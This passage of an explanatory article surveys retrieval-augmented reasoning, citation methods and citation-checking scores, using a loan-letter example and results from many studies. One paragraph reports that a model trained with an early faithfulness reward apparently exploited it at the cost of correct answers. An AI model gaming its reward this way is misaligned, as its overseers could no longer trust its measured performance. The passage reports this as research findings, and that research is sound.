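| I need the maker of Lost Gravity, then the maker's country. | search: Lost Gravity | The opening of the page, with no maker |
| The page may name the maker further down. | lookup: manufactured | A sentence that names Mack Rides |
| Now I need the country of Mack Rides. | search: Mack Rides | A sentence that calls it a German company |
| The country is Germany. | finish: Germany | |

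ReAct beat a chain of thought without search at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%), but did slightly worse on HotpotQA, a set of two-step questions (27.4% against 29.4%). Its search tool was deliberately weak, which may explain part of the lower HotpotQA score. The best result on HotpotQA, 35.1%, came from running ReAct first and, if it produced no answer within seven steps, taking the most common answer from 21 chains of thought.

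In some settings, ReAct may work for reasons other than its thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success in a game about household tasks to worked examples that closely resemble the task. When Yao and colleagues removed the thoughts but kept the searches, the score on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, fell only from 27.4% to 25.7%.

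Trivedi and colleagues' method, IRCoT, uses each sentence of the model's reasoning as the next search query. The system first searches with the question, and the model writes one sentence from the results, such as "Lost Gravity was manufactured by Mack Rides." Searching with that sentence brings up a passage on the company, from which the model writes "Mack Rides is a company from Germany." The loop stops when a sentence contains "answer is" or after eight steps. The model then answers the question afresh from all the collected passages, at most 15. With GPT-3, IRCoT found 11.3 to 22.6 percentage points more of the needed passages than a single search. On one of the four datasets, the search improved but the answers didn't, probably because GPT-3 could already supply the relevant facts without retrieval.

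In *Chain-of-Note* (2023), the model writes a note on each retrieved passage before it answers, assessing the passage's relevance to the question. For the roller coaster, one note would record that the maker is Mack Rides and that the passage doesn't give a country. If another passage covers Mack Rides, its note supplies the country. If none does, the model can combine the useful passage with what it already knows, or admit that it doesn't know. A reader can at least see from the notes which of these happened. *DeepNote* (2024) adds further searches. It prompts the model to propose two new questions based on the notes so far, such as "Where is Mack Rides based?", and to add to the notes in the original wording of the passages.

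Search-R1 uses reinforcement learning instead of worked examples. The model writes its thoughts, queries and answer in separately marked blocks, and the system inserts the retrieved text after each query. A run on the roller coaster question looks much like the ReAct one: a thought about the missing maker, a query for it, a thought about the missing country, another query, and "Germany". Training rewards the model when its final answer matches the correct one, so it has to learn by trial and error when to search and what to search for. *Learning to Program Retrievals* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write short search programs. Such a program might run a keyword search and an embedding search with different wordings, merge and rerank the results, and put only the best three passages in the model's input.

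Kim and colleagues compared these methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B. The table gives the share of answers that match a reference answer exactly, ignoring details such as capital letters. Natural Questions contains mostly one-step questions.

| Method | Average of seven datasets | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.0% | 18.3% | 4.1% |
| Chain of thought | 26.4% | 20.0% | 5.5% |
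| One search, then answer | 31.7% | 33.7% | 7.1% |
| IRCoT | 32.0% | 28.7% | 13.5% |
| Search-R1 | 49.4% | 52.3% | 23.0% |
| Search programs | 53.1% | 54.8% | 28.2% |

Alternating between reasoning and search nearly doubled the score on MuSiQue but lowered it on Natural Questions, where one search is often enough. The large gain came with training. Some of that gain, though probably only a small part, may reflect practice at giving short answers in the expected form, since the trained systems learned from two of the seven datasets. The same model trained with reinforcement learning but no search had that practice too, and it averaged only 30.2%.

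### Letting a program compute the answer

In all of these methods, the model writes the steps and then the answer, and nothing forces the answer to follow from the steps. Faithful CoT, which Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2023, closes that gap for some problems. The model translates the question into a program, and a solver, such as a Python interpreter or a logic engine, runs the program to get the answer. For the roller coaster, the program could consist of two facts and a rule:

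made_by(Lost Gravity, Mack Rides)

based_in(Mack Rides, Germany)

made_in(x, z) if made_by(x, y) and based_in(y, z)

The solver matches the facts to the rule and returns Germany. If someone replaces Germany with Austria in the second line, the solver returns Austria, so the stated steps do produce the answer. The program also makes visible the rule's assumption that a company makes its products in its home country. A German company could build its roller coasters elsewhere, so a careful reader would want a passage about the factory's location.

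The guarantee covers only the step from the program to the answer. The model still writes the program, and the program doesn't show why the model wrote it that way. In the loan case, the rule "refuse if repayments / income > 0.40" gives the right result for most applicants but omits the exception for those with a guarantor. The solver will apply the rule anyway, and people can find the omission only by comparing the program with the policy.

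Where a problem can be translated into formal expressions, giving it to a solver also tends to be more accurate than reasoning in written steps. Sprague and colleagues separated maths and logic problems into planning (turning the question into formal expressions) and execution (working them out). Written steps mainly helped with execution, and a solver did that part better.

But many questions can't be translated. Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it fits a natural and widely accepted formal system, as 12 × 4 does. Their counterexample is the question of where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. Someone could invent predicates for rivers, cups and waterfalls, but there is no agreed system for choosing them, and the model would have to put the answer into the program itself. Murder mysteries fall in between. The rule that a murderer has a motive,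 the means and an opportunity is easy to write down, but the model has to decide from the story whether the gardener had a motive. Explaining a lending decision involves the same mixture if the policy contains both a 40% limit and a clause about "exceptional hardship".

### Wrong steps and remembered steps

A long chain of thought can produce an unreliable explanation even when each step looks reliable, because errors have more chances to occur. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the whole chain is right 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. For the whole chain to be right 95% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, since a model may correct an earlier mistake, or one misreading may spoil several steps.

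Search can make an early error harder to notice. Suppose the model wrongly writes that Bolliger & Mabillard, another roller coaster maker, built Lost Gravity. The next search finds a passage that correctly says the company is Swiss, and the model answers "Switzerland". The passage supports the last step and the answer follows from it, so someone who checks only the final citation will miss the error. To find it, they must also check which company built the ride.

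Models also fill in steps from parametric knowledge. Yao and colleagues read 100 ReAct runs and 100 chain-of-thought runs without search on HotpotQA by hand. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without search and none of ReAct's. Among correct answers, 14% of the chains without search contained invented facts or reasoning, compared with 6% for ReAct. Of ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, which included repeating the same thoughts and actions in a loop, and 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. In a similar check of 40 questions per dataset, Trivedi and colleagues found that IRCoT cut the number of chains with factual errors by up to half.

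A step from memory isn't always a mistake. Ma and Hewitt found that reasoning helps models remember facts. When they made models skip it, scores on questions answered without any documents fell by 6.9 points on average. After they trained a model to recall facts better, it often stated the right answer earlier in its chain of thought rather than reasoning more deeply. They conclude that reasoning for recall "need not be deductive or human-interpretable", since anything that brings up the memory will do. If an explanation is supposed to rest on passages, a developer can look for remembered steps by checking which passage supports each step in the chain.

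### Training models to use what they retrieve

Search agents also retrieve good passages and then ignore them. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Beyond Correctness* by checking whether each query in an agent's written record follows from the thought before it, whether each thought after a search properly uses the retrieved text, and whether the final answer appears in the last thought. On HotpotQA, 81.7% of Search-R1's queries and 77.4% of its answers passed, but an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) passed only 56.4% of the thoughts for their use of retrieved text.

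Accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. Another version of Search-R1, trained with an extra reward for correct formatting, answered 43.6% of the questions correctly, almost the same as the original's 43.3%, but only 23.6% of its thoughts passed. It often went straight from the retrieved text to the next query without describing what the text contained. Some of the difference in pass rates may reflect how much the model writes down, since a model can use a passage without mentioning it. Either way, the omission makes the reasoning harder for a reader to follow.

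Zhou and colleagues then used the check as a training signal in a method called VERITAS. It keeps the reward for a correct answer and adds a small reward, weighted at 0.05, for thoughts that properly use the retrieved text. A large judge would be too slow for training, so they trained a smaller model to reproduce its verdicts. The smaller model's verdicts matched a human's on 91 of 100 examples. Across seven datasets, the share of thoughts that passed the check rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and the share of correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%.

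Zhou and colleagues introduced the added reward only after the first round of training. When they applied it from the start, 76.6% of thoughts passed but only 43.3% of answers were correct. They interpret this as the model exploiting the reward at the expense of its answers. They may be right, particularly as the same small judge both gave the reward and measured the result. But 43.3% is no worse than ordinary Search-R1, so the early reward could be better for a system meant mainly to explain, if human readers confirmed that the thoughts had improved.

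In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave out the search and train a model to reason over a fixed set of passages, some relevant and some not. In their method, CRAFT, the model writes a plan, a list of the passages it will use, its reasoning and then the answer. Training rewards the correct format, the right list of passages and the right answer. A fourth reward comes from an LLM judge, which checks that the reasoning follows the plan, cites only the listed passages, is supported by them and leads to the answer. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model. The number before each slash is the share of correct answers, and the number after it is the share of responses that the judge found consistent and supported.

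| Training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 / 58.5 | 56.5 / 83.3 | 57.9 / 76.9 |
| Answer only, no written reasoning | 50.0 / – | 59.8 / – | 60.3 / – |
| CRAFT without the judge's reward | 51.5 / 82.0 | 62.5 / 94.8 | 76.5 / 94.7 |
| Full CRAFT | 53.1 / 83.9 | 64.1 / 96.3 | 78.2 / 96.8 |

Training for well-supported reasoning didn't reduce accuracy here. The last two rows are the fairest test because they differ only in the judge's reward, and adding it raises both numbers by about 2 points on each dataset. Most of the improvement in support came from rewarding correct answers and correct lists of passages, without the judge. This is encouraging because those rewards take little compute. Rewarding the list does require a dataset that labels the correct passages, and most company archives have no such labels.

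Like Zhou and colleagues, Liu and colleagues used the same judge for training and scoring, but they checked it more thoroughly. Two people assessed 500 responses and agreed with the judge 93% of the time on average. Model size also matters, since a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to produce the format but got almost every answer wrong.

Both studies measure whether the written steps fit the passages and each other, and call this "faithfulness". Liu and colleagues state that they don't claim to recover the model's internal computation. Reasoning written to justify an answer the model had already reached could pass every check.

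## Writing the explanation and citing sources

Once a system has found its passages, and perhaps reasoned over them, the model has to write an explanation for someone to read. Suppose the lender gives a model its policy, the application form and the score sheet, with the prompt "Write a friendly, thorough letter explaining why we refused this loan, with citations." The model might write:

> We never lend to anyone whose repayments exceed 40% of income (policy). Yours are 45%, and lenders everywhere treat that as a warning sign (policy). Your short employment was another major reason for our decision (score sheet). If you cut your repayments to 1,200 a month, we will approve your loan (policy).

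Every sentence has both a citation and a fault. "Never" leaves out the policy's exception for applicants with a guarantor. "Lenders everywhere" is an example of blending, because the citation makes a remark from the model's parametric knowledge look like part of the policy. "Major reason" overstates the effect of short employment, which took only 0.06 off a score that would have been too low anyway. The sources don't support the promise of approval, because the policy covers only whom the lender declines. The prompt makes these faults likely because it calls for a thorough letter but sets no limits on where the material may come from.

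### When a passage contradicts the model's memory

Blending parametric knowledge with the retrieved passages does the most harm when the two contradict each other. A model whose training data often mentions another lender's limit may write that number instead of the 40% in the passages.

Whether a model follows the text it is given or its own memory depends heavily on the instructions. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with a false sentence, such as one that named the wrong director. Given only the sentence and the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time. When the models first answered from memory and then saw the false sentence as a "new source", the rates fell to 85.1% and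 84.0%. They fell furthest for well-known subjects. Claude switched to the false answer for 95.3% of the subjects with the least-viewed Wikipedia pages and 71.7% of those with the most-viewed pages.

Changing the instruction had a much larger effect. On 100 of the questions, all five models followed the false sentence every time when the prompt restricted them to the document. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it in only 6% to 12% of cases, but Llama 4 Maverick still did in 51% and DeepSeek V3 in 71%. The false documents were single made-up sentences, and the models often had no correct answer to fall back on, since they knew only 40% to 62% of the answers without a document. Still, the results suggest that an instruction to use only the documents works well on current models,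 but that it also makes them repeat a false document as readily as a true one.

Smaller open models are less predictable. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 of them false statements like "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models relied more on memory. Replacing the bare statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow the supplied text. But the wording of the question alone could change a model's reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points, and post-training made some model families rely more on memory and others more on the supplied text. A developer therefore can't assume that a result from one prompt holds for another.

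The type of fact may matter too. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages have the least influence on facts that change over time or that people dispute. That would be unfortunate, because changing facts are a main reason to use retrieval. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect, using the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry, and found none, but the test questions were mostly about facts that don't change, such as who directed a film.

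### Strict and soft use of passages

Elchafei and colleagues compared three prompts that differed in whether the model could use retrieved passages, general knowledge or both. In strict RAG, the model could use only the retrieved evidence and had to reply "NO_ANSWER" if the evidence did not clearly support an answer. In soft RAG, it could combine the evidence with general knowledge. The third prompt included no passages. Each model answered the smaller questions one by one and then merged the results into a final answer. The table gives the average F1 score, which measures word overlap between the final answer and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

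| Questions | Model | Strict RAG | Soft RAG | No retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, complex | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.176 | 0.357 | 0.340 |
| Medical, complex | GPT-4o mini | 0.089 | 0.161 | 0.127 |
| Medical, complex | Llama 3 8B | 0.226 | 0.306 | 0.306 |
| HotpotQA, hard | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.473 | 0.579 | 0.515 |
| HotpotQA, hard | GPT-4o mini | 0.411 | 0.609 | 0.427 |
| HotpotQA, hard | Llama 3 8B | 0.149 | 0.296 | 0.195 |

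Strict RAG came last in every row, behind even the models that had no passages. Elchafei and colleagues conclude that models often override good evidence, and do so more on HotpotQA (42.3% of the smaller questions) than in the medical test. But they infer an override whenever strict RAG fails and another setting succeeds, which can also happen when the passages don't contain the answer. In their own example, the question was which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl later won the Heisman Trophy. The search returned similar-looking passages, an automatic check found little or no support in them for the answer, and the model in strict mode replied "NO_ANSWER". They count this as an override, but it looks more like a correct refusal, so the true rate of overrides could be much lower.

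The F1 score has the same problem, since it gives no credit for declining to answer and full credit for a correct answer from memory. For the loan letter, strict use makes sense for the lender's rules, the applicant's figures and the decision. The model could still use general knowledge to explain what a guarantor is, as long as it doesn't cite the policy for that explanation.

Strict use works only if the model is allowed to leave a question open. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers, recommends explicitly permitting the model to say "I don't know". The guide gives no figures for the effect, but the advice is easy to follow.

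### Citing while writing or afterwards

A model can write each citation along with its claim, or a system can add citations to a finished draft. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) finds that 58% of the methods that use external sources retrieve them before writing and 18% look for them afterwards. Citing in one pass is fast, but *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that it relies on the model following the citation format. Tracing sources afterwards can be more precise and works with models that have no training in citation, but it requires a second stage.

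Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B for nearly all the methods. On one set of general questions, the most advanced method that cited afterwards covered 75% of the correct sources, against 37% for the one that cited while writing. In a test of factual claims, citing while writing covered 27% of the correct sources but scored 94% for correctness, while citing afterwards covered 74% and scored 75%. Human raters found that sources backed every claim in 78% of the responses with later citations and 69% of the others. They also found made-up citations, or citations to sources outside the collection, in 37% and 41% of cases respectively. Much of the lead of the advanced method for citing afterwards may come from its repeated searches and citation checks rather than from when it cites.

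Adding citations after the text is written can improve support without improving citation faithfulness, because the sources are chosen to justify existing text (post-rationalisation). This may be enough for a reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true, but not for a developer who wants to trace the source of a mistake.

A system can also combine a draft with evidence. *VeriCite* (2025) writes a first answer, separately draws statements from selected passages, and builds the final answer from both. Removing either the first answer or the statements made the final answers substantially less correct. Removing the automatic check of whether the sources support the statements hardly changed correctness, so a developer who measures only correctness could easily drop a step meant to protect the citations.

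### Quotations and exact locations

When a citation points to a whole document, the reader has to find the relevant sentence. One remedy is to have the model extract quotations first and write from them, which Anthropic recommends for documents of more than 20,000 tokens. Another is to put a quotation after every claim. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with two small models in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026).

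The simplest was to ask for quotations in the prompt. On biomedical questions, Qwen3-8B scored 58.1 out of 100 for citing the right documents but only 6.2 for quoting the right text. A stricter method controls the output token by token. A program keeps track of whether the model is writing a claim, a document number or a quotation, and inside a quotation it blocks any token that departs from the source. The last method lets the model write freely and then replaces each inexact quotation with the most similar text in the cited document, provided the two are similar enough:

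similarity = words in both texts / words in either text

The threshold is 0.7. On a set of general questions, Qwen3-8B's score for quoting the right text rose from 12.8 with the prompt alone to 55.1 with token control and 61.9 with replacement. But on the biomedical questions, replacement lowered the other model's score from 28.8 to 20.9.

Replacement can also hide the cause of an error. Suppose the model misquotes the policy as "This does apply to applicants with a guarantor", leaving out "not". The misquotation shares 8 of 9 words with the original, a similarity of 0.89, so the system replaces it with the correct sentence. The claim before it, which the model wrote using the wrong rule, is unchanged. A reader who compares the two will at least see the contradiction.

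Yeginbergen and colleagues found two other patterns that a developer can check for. On the biomedical questions, 81.8% of citations went to the first two of five documents. The models also cited least when answering yes-or-no questions, often giving only a "yes" or "no" first. Applicants often ask such questions ("Would a guarantor have helped?"), so the prompt should tell the model to give the evidence before the answer.

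Some model developers now offer citation as a built-in feature. Anthropic's *Citations* splits each document into sentences and returns the response in blocks that contain the exact cited text, the document's number and the text's position in the document. The model generates only a pointer and the system looks up the words, so copying errors can't occur. The feature also cites only locations within the supplied documents. In Anthropic's own tests, it cited more completely and precisely than prompts did. OpenAI gives developers prompt wording for citations with line numbers, including a rule to cite only results that support the text.

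An exact pointer shows that the cited words exist, but not that they support the claim. A citation could accurately quote the sentence about the 40% limit and still leave out the guarantor exception. Anthropic lets developers define their own blocks, so the lender could store the rule and its exception as one block, and any citation of the rule would then show both. Developers also have to check for missing citations, because the feature doesn't guarantee one for every value and a prompt that demands only JSON may produce few or none.

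Quotation doesn't suit every claim, because good explanations also summarise and draw conclusions. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the model label the link between each sentence and its source as quotation, compression (a summary) or inference. In the loan letter, the 40% limit is a quotation, while "45% of your income" is an inference from two figures. Readers can use the label to decide whether to compare wording or check a calculation. Models handled quotation best and did much worse on compression and inference. Without special training, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.9 out of 100 for naming the right source sentences with the right labels, and GPT-5 scored 17.9. A small model that Wei and colleagues trained on the same kind of labels reached 51.2. The scoring is strict because it requires an exact match with the reference, even though a different sentence might support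 the claim equally well.

A popular safeguard can also go wrong with inferred claims. Anthropic suggests having the model look for a quotation to support each claim in its draft and remove any claim without one. This would remove the promise of approval from the faulty letter but, if applied too literally, would also remove the 45% figure, which no document states.

### A better letter

The lender could combine several of these measures in one prompt:

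> Write a letter to the applicant explaining why we refused this loan. First copy out every sentence in the three documents that is relevant to the decision, including exceptions. Write the letter from those quotations only. After each claim, name the document that supports it, and show any calculation. Do not add general knowledge about lending. If the documents do not cover something the applicant will want to know, say so.

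A good response, after the list of quotations, would be:

> We decline applicants whose repayments exceed 40% of income (policy, sentence 1). You repay 1,350 out of a monthly income of 3,000 (application form), and 1,350 / 3,000 = 45%. The limit does not apply to applicants with a guarantor (policy, sentence 2), but your form does not name one. Your score of 0.38 was also below the minimum of 0.50, mainly because of your repayments (score sheet). Our documents do not say whether we would approve a loan if your repayments were lower.

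The letter is drier, but someone at the lender could check it in a minute or two. The list of quotations also helps locate errors. If the guarantor sentence is missing from the list, the error happened before the model began the letter, in either the search or the copying. If the sentence is on the list but not in the letter, the model dropped it while writing.

### Questions the reader did not ask

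"Your repayments are too high" would answer the applicant's question about why the lender refused the loan, but the applicant probably also wants to know what counts as too high, whether there are exceptions and what would change the result. Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026), in *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, build on the philosopher Peter Achinstein's theory that explaining means answering a question together with the unspoken questions around it. They point out that ordinary RAG searches only for the question the user typed, so the model fills in the background from parametric knowledge and the explanation departs from its source.

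They tested this on programming textbooks for Java, Python and Pharo, a less common language. For each book they took 30 of the most viewed questions on Stack Overflow, 90 in all, such as "What is dependency injection?" Six models answered with and without retrieval: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral. The RAG systems supplied up to ten passages of about 150 tokens each, and the prompt required a page reference for every statement.

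To measure source adherence, the researchers split each answer into clauses, embedded them and compared them with clauses from the textbook. A clause counted as adherent if its similarity to some textbook clause was at least 0.7. Without retrieval, the median adherence was 0%. With basic RAG, the median ranged from 22.2% for GPT-4o to 40% for GPT-3.5-turbo, or typically two or three clauses per answer. Much of the remaining content came from the models' own knowledge, especially in the examples. When asked how to read a Pharo file with a particular encoding, GPT-4o recommended a component called UTF8TextConverter, which the Pharo book never mentions.

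Their remedy, chain-of-illocution prompting, adds the unspoken questions to the search. Beforehand, a model writes the questions that each paragraph of the textbook answers, which gave 40,737 questions for the Java book. When a user asks something, the system takes the 25 most similar questions from this bank and adds some of the form "What is X?" for terms in the user's question. It searches the book for each question and discards any that return nothing. If several questions return the same passage, the system keeps that passage only for the closest match. It then puts the five questions with the best-matching passages into the prompt, together with those passages and the original question. For dependency injection, one of the five was "What is dependency in the context of classes?"

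Median adherence rose from 33.3% to 54.5% for the smaller Llama 3, from 33.3% to 46.4% for the larger one, from 40% to 51.9% for GPT-3.5-turbo and from 23.6% to 35.4% for Mistral. The gain for GPT-4o was small enough to be due to chance, and Mixtral's was weak. Answers stayed about the same length and contained one or two more adherent clauses on average. The new method also puts more of the book into the prompt, which could explain part of the gain. However, the researchers saw little difference when they varied the number of passages in the basic system.

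The method could help the lender when splitting a document separates an exception from its rule. A bank of questions drawn from the policy might include "Who is exempt from the 40% limit?", and searching with that question should retrieve the sentence about guarantors even when searching with the applicant's question doesn't.

The adherence score measures how closely an answer matches the textbook, not whether it is correct. The models without retrieval scored 0% while answering the questions correctly. A correct answer about converting text to a number in Java should share some content with a Java textbook, so the score probably reflects wording as well as content. It also doesn't test whether the textbook supports the answer. A clause that drops a "not" may still closely resemble the original, and a useful new example lowers the score. The score doesn't measure completeness either, so an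 answer could get 100% by repeating one relevant sentence and leaving out everything else the reader needs.

Keeping closer to the retrieved passages can even produce a false answer. The Pharo book rarely mentions an operation called "yourself", and the search missed those mentions. The smaller models, which kept closer to the passages, wrote that the operation doesn't exist. The larger ones mostly avoided the mistake by drawing on information from their training. Instructions that let a model say the sources don't answer a question should therefore also give it precise wording, such as "these passages do not mention it", which would have been true here.

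Sovrano and Bacchelli also asked programmers to rate answers from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, and kept the ratings from 165 programmers. Satisfaction, relevance and perceived correctness did not fall significantly when the system used chain-of-illocution prompting instead of basic RAG. Neither system clearly beat the same model without retrieval, which is unsurprising for popular questions that the models could already answer. The researchers removed the page references before showing the answers, so the raters could not see which claims came from the book.

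## Checking whether the cited source supports the claim

A citation is useful only if the source supports the claim, and models still make claims that go beyond the text they are given. The latest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a supplied document, according to an October 2026 leaderboard quoted in *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026).

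The checker can be a person, a small specialised model or a general language model, and the procedure is much the same for all three. The checker splits the text into claims, identifies which ones need a citation, reads the cited passages, checks whether they support the claims, and combines the results into a score.

### From text to claims

A sentence often makes more than one claim, and a source may support only some of them. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) describes two steps for separating them. Suppose a letter says "They take up 45% of your income, which is over our limit." Decomposition splits this into "They take up 45% of your income" and "This is over our limit". Decontextualisation then rewrites each part so that a reader can understand it on its own. The first part becomes "The applicant's repayments take up 45% of the applicant's income."

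Language models are good at extracting claims from a response. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. Only one claim misstated the response, though 13 others made no sense without the surrounding text.

Some sentences, such as "Thank you for applying", need no citation. For the rest, the checker has to match citations to claims, which is hard when one citation follows several sentences. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, apply the citation to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, apply it only to the nearest sentence that makes a claim. If the source doesn't support an earlier claim, the first rule counts that as a bad citation, while the second counts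 it as a missing citation.

### Citation recall and precision

The standard scores come from Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, who introduced a test called ALCE:

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / all claims

citation precision = citations that contribute to a fully supported claim / all citations

For recall, the checker reads all the passages cited for a claim together and judges whether they fully support it. For precision, it looks at each citation separately. A citation counts only if the claim has full support and the cited passage either supports the claim alone or is needed for the other passages to support it. A second source that repeats the first still counts, because readers may want more than one source for an important claim.

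A version of the loan letter with five claims and six citations shows how this works.

| Claim | Citations | Full support? | Citations that contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| We decline applicants whose repayments exceed 40% of income. | policy | yes | 1 of 1 |
| Your repayments are 45% of your income, which is over our limit. | application form, policy | yes | 2 of 2 |
| Your score of 0.38 was below the minimum of 0.50. | score sheet, policy | yes | 1 of 2 |
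| Short employment was a major reason for your low score. | score sheet | no | 0 of 1 |
| We will approve your loan if you repay less. | none | no | – |

Recall is 3/5 = 60%, and precision is 4/6 = 67%. The policy doesn't contribute to the third claim because it doesn't mention scores and the score sheet is enough on its own. The score sheet lists only a small deduction for short employment, so it only partly supports the fourth claim and gets no credit. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) gives half credit for partial support, which would raise the letter's recall to 70%.

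Neither score penalises omissions. The letter doesn't mention the exception for applicants with a guarantor, and it would get the same scores even if the applicant had a guarantor. Gao and colleagues point out that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it, so they also measure whether the answer is fluent and correct.

Support scores also don't measure whether the system found the right sources. With the longer extracts, Chaganti's small model scored equally well for support when given the right papers and when given whatever the search returned. In another test, dropping or rewriting weakly supported claims raised the model's support score, but it cited fewer of the right papers.

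### People, entailment models and LLM judges

Gao and colleagues automated the judging with an entailment model, which is trained to decide whether one text follows from another. It agreed with people on 85.1% of verdicts about whether a claim had full support, and on 77.6% of verdicts about single citations. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

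κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's κ measures how much two checkers agree beyond chance. If each passes half of the claims, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 85% agreement gives κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Gao and colleagues compared human judgments with an automatic checking model and report a κ of 0.698 for full support and 0.525 for single citations. On single citations, the model gave lower precision scores because it could not recognise partial support.

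An automatic checker's scores can be misleading when the same checker was used to select the answers. Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On one dataset, this raised automatic recall from 75.3% to 83.9%, but human-judged recall rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%. Nearly half of the apparent gain came from choosing answers whose automatic scores were too high.

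Small specialised checkers can match much larger general models. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), a small model called MiniCheck scored higher than GPT-4o on six of eleven datasets, tied on two and scored lower on three. Even the best systems still make many errors. Hobbs and Hinson combined three models and tested the combination on 29,320 claims from the same family of datasets. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims, was 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson work for the company that built the system, but their result is level with the best single model on the public leaderboard. On a dataset of answers to experts' questions, the leading systems scored about 60%, where guessing gives 50%.

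Two of the three models, used alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and flagged about 67% of unsupported ones. Suppose a checker with those rates checks 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported. It correctly flags 67 and wrongly flags 99, so most of the claims it flags are supported. Among the 834 claims it accepts, 33 are unsupported, or about 4% compared with the original 10%. Such a checker can help decide which claims a person should read first, but it can't replace human review.

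LLM judges are more flexible because developers can change the grading rules by rewriting the prompt. The judges' agreement with people varies widely. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three LLM judges agreed with human annotators on 80.4% to 95.0% of claims, while two annotators agreed with each other on 87.8% of a smaller set. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) found only 69% agreement between an LLM judge and experts on whether citations fully supported claims in scientific reports. The judge was usually more lenient than the experts.

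Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o and human judges gave the same grade to just 56% of 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages. The grades were full, partial and no support, and agreement is less likely with three grades than with two. GPT-4o chose "no support" for 18% of the pairs, while the human judges chose it for 35%. On a separate set of pairs, where the human judges could see GPT-4o's grade, agreement was higher, at 72%, probably in part because the grade influenced them.

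Human verdicts can also be wrong. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the pairs again to study the disagreements. This person agreed more with GPT-4o (κ = 0.27) than with the original human judges (κ = 0.07), though both values are low.

The most expensive LLM judge may not check citations much better than a cheaper one. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight LLM judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations. On factual support, κ ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, and the differences in accuracy were too small to rank the judges reliably, although the most expensive judge cost about 49 times as much as the cheapest.

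The correct labels in that test came from six LLM judges and a person who reviewed every decision and settled the disputes. In the 115 disputes about support, each judge matched the person's verdict only 43% to 67% of the time. It therefore makes sense to run two or more cheap judges and have a person check the claims on which they disagree, along with a sample of the rest, because judges can agree on a wrong verdict.

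### Finding where the errors begin

A score for a finished report shows how often its citations fail but not where the failures begin. Their origin is hard to trace in deep research systems, in which several language models search the web, take notes and write a long report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced the errors in three open systems: AI-Q from Nvidia, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each system, a searcher extracts or summarises web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report.

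Hirsch and colleagues compare each component's output with the text that component received, so inherited errors don't count against it. An LLM judge finds the parts of the input that support an output sentence, then checks whether the sentence keeps their citations. There are four types of error, and the examples below assume that the notes read: "The limit is 40% (policy). The applicant is at 45% (form). Such limits are common."

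| Error | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The input does not fully support the sentence. | "The limit is 35% (policy)." |
| Uncited input reliance | The sentence depends on input that had no citation. | "Such limits are common (policy)." |
| Uncited output | The input had a citation, but the sentence has none. | "The limit is 40%." |
| Insufficient citations | The sentence leaves out a citation it needs. | "The applicant is over the limit (form)." |

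They ran the systems on 20 research questions and sampled between 110 and 200 outputs from each component. The next table gives the share of these outputs that had an error.

| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
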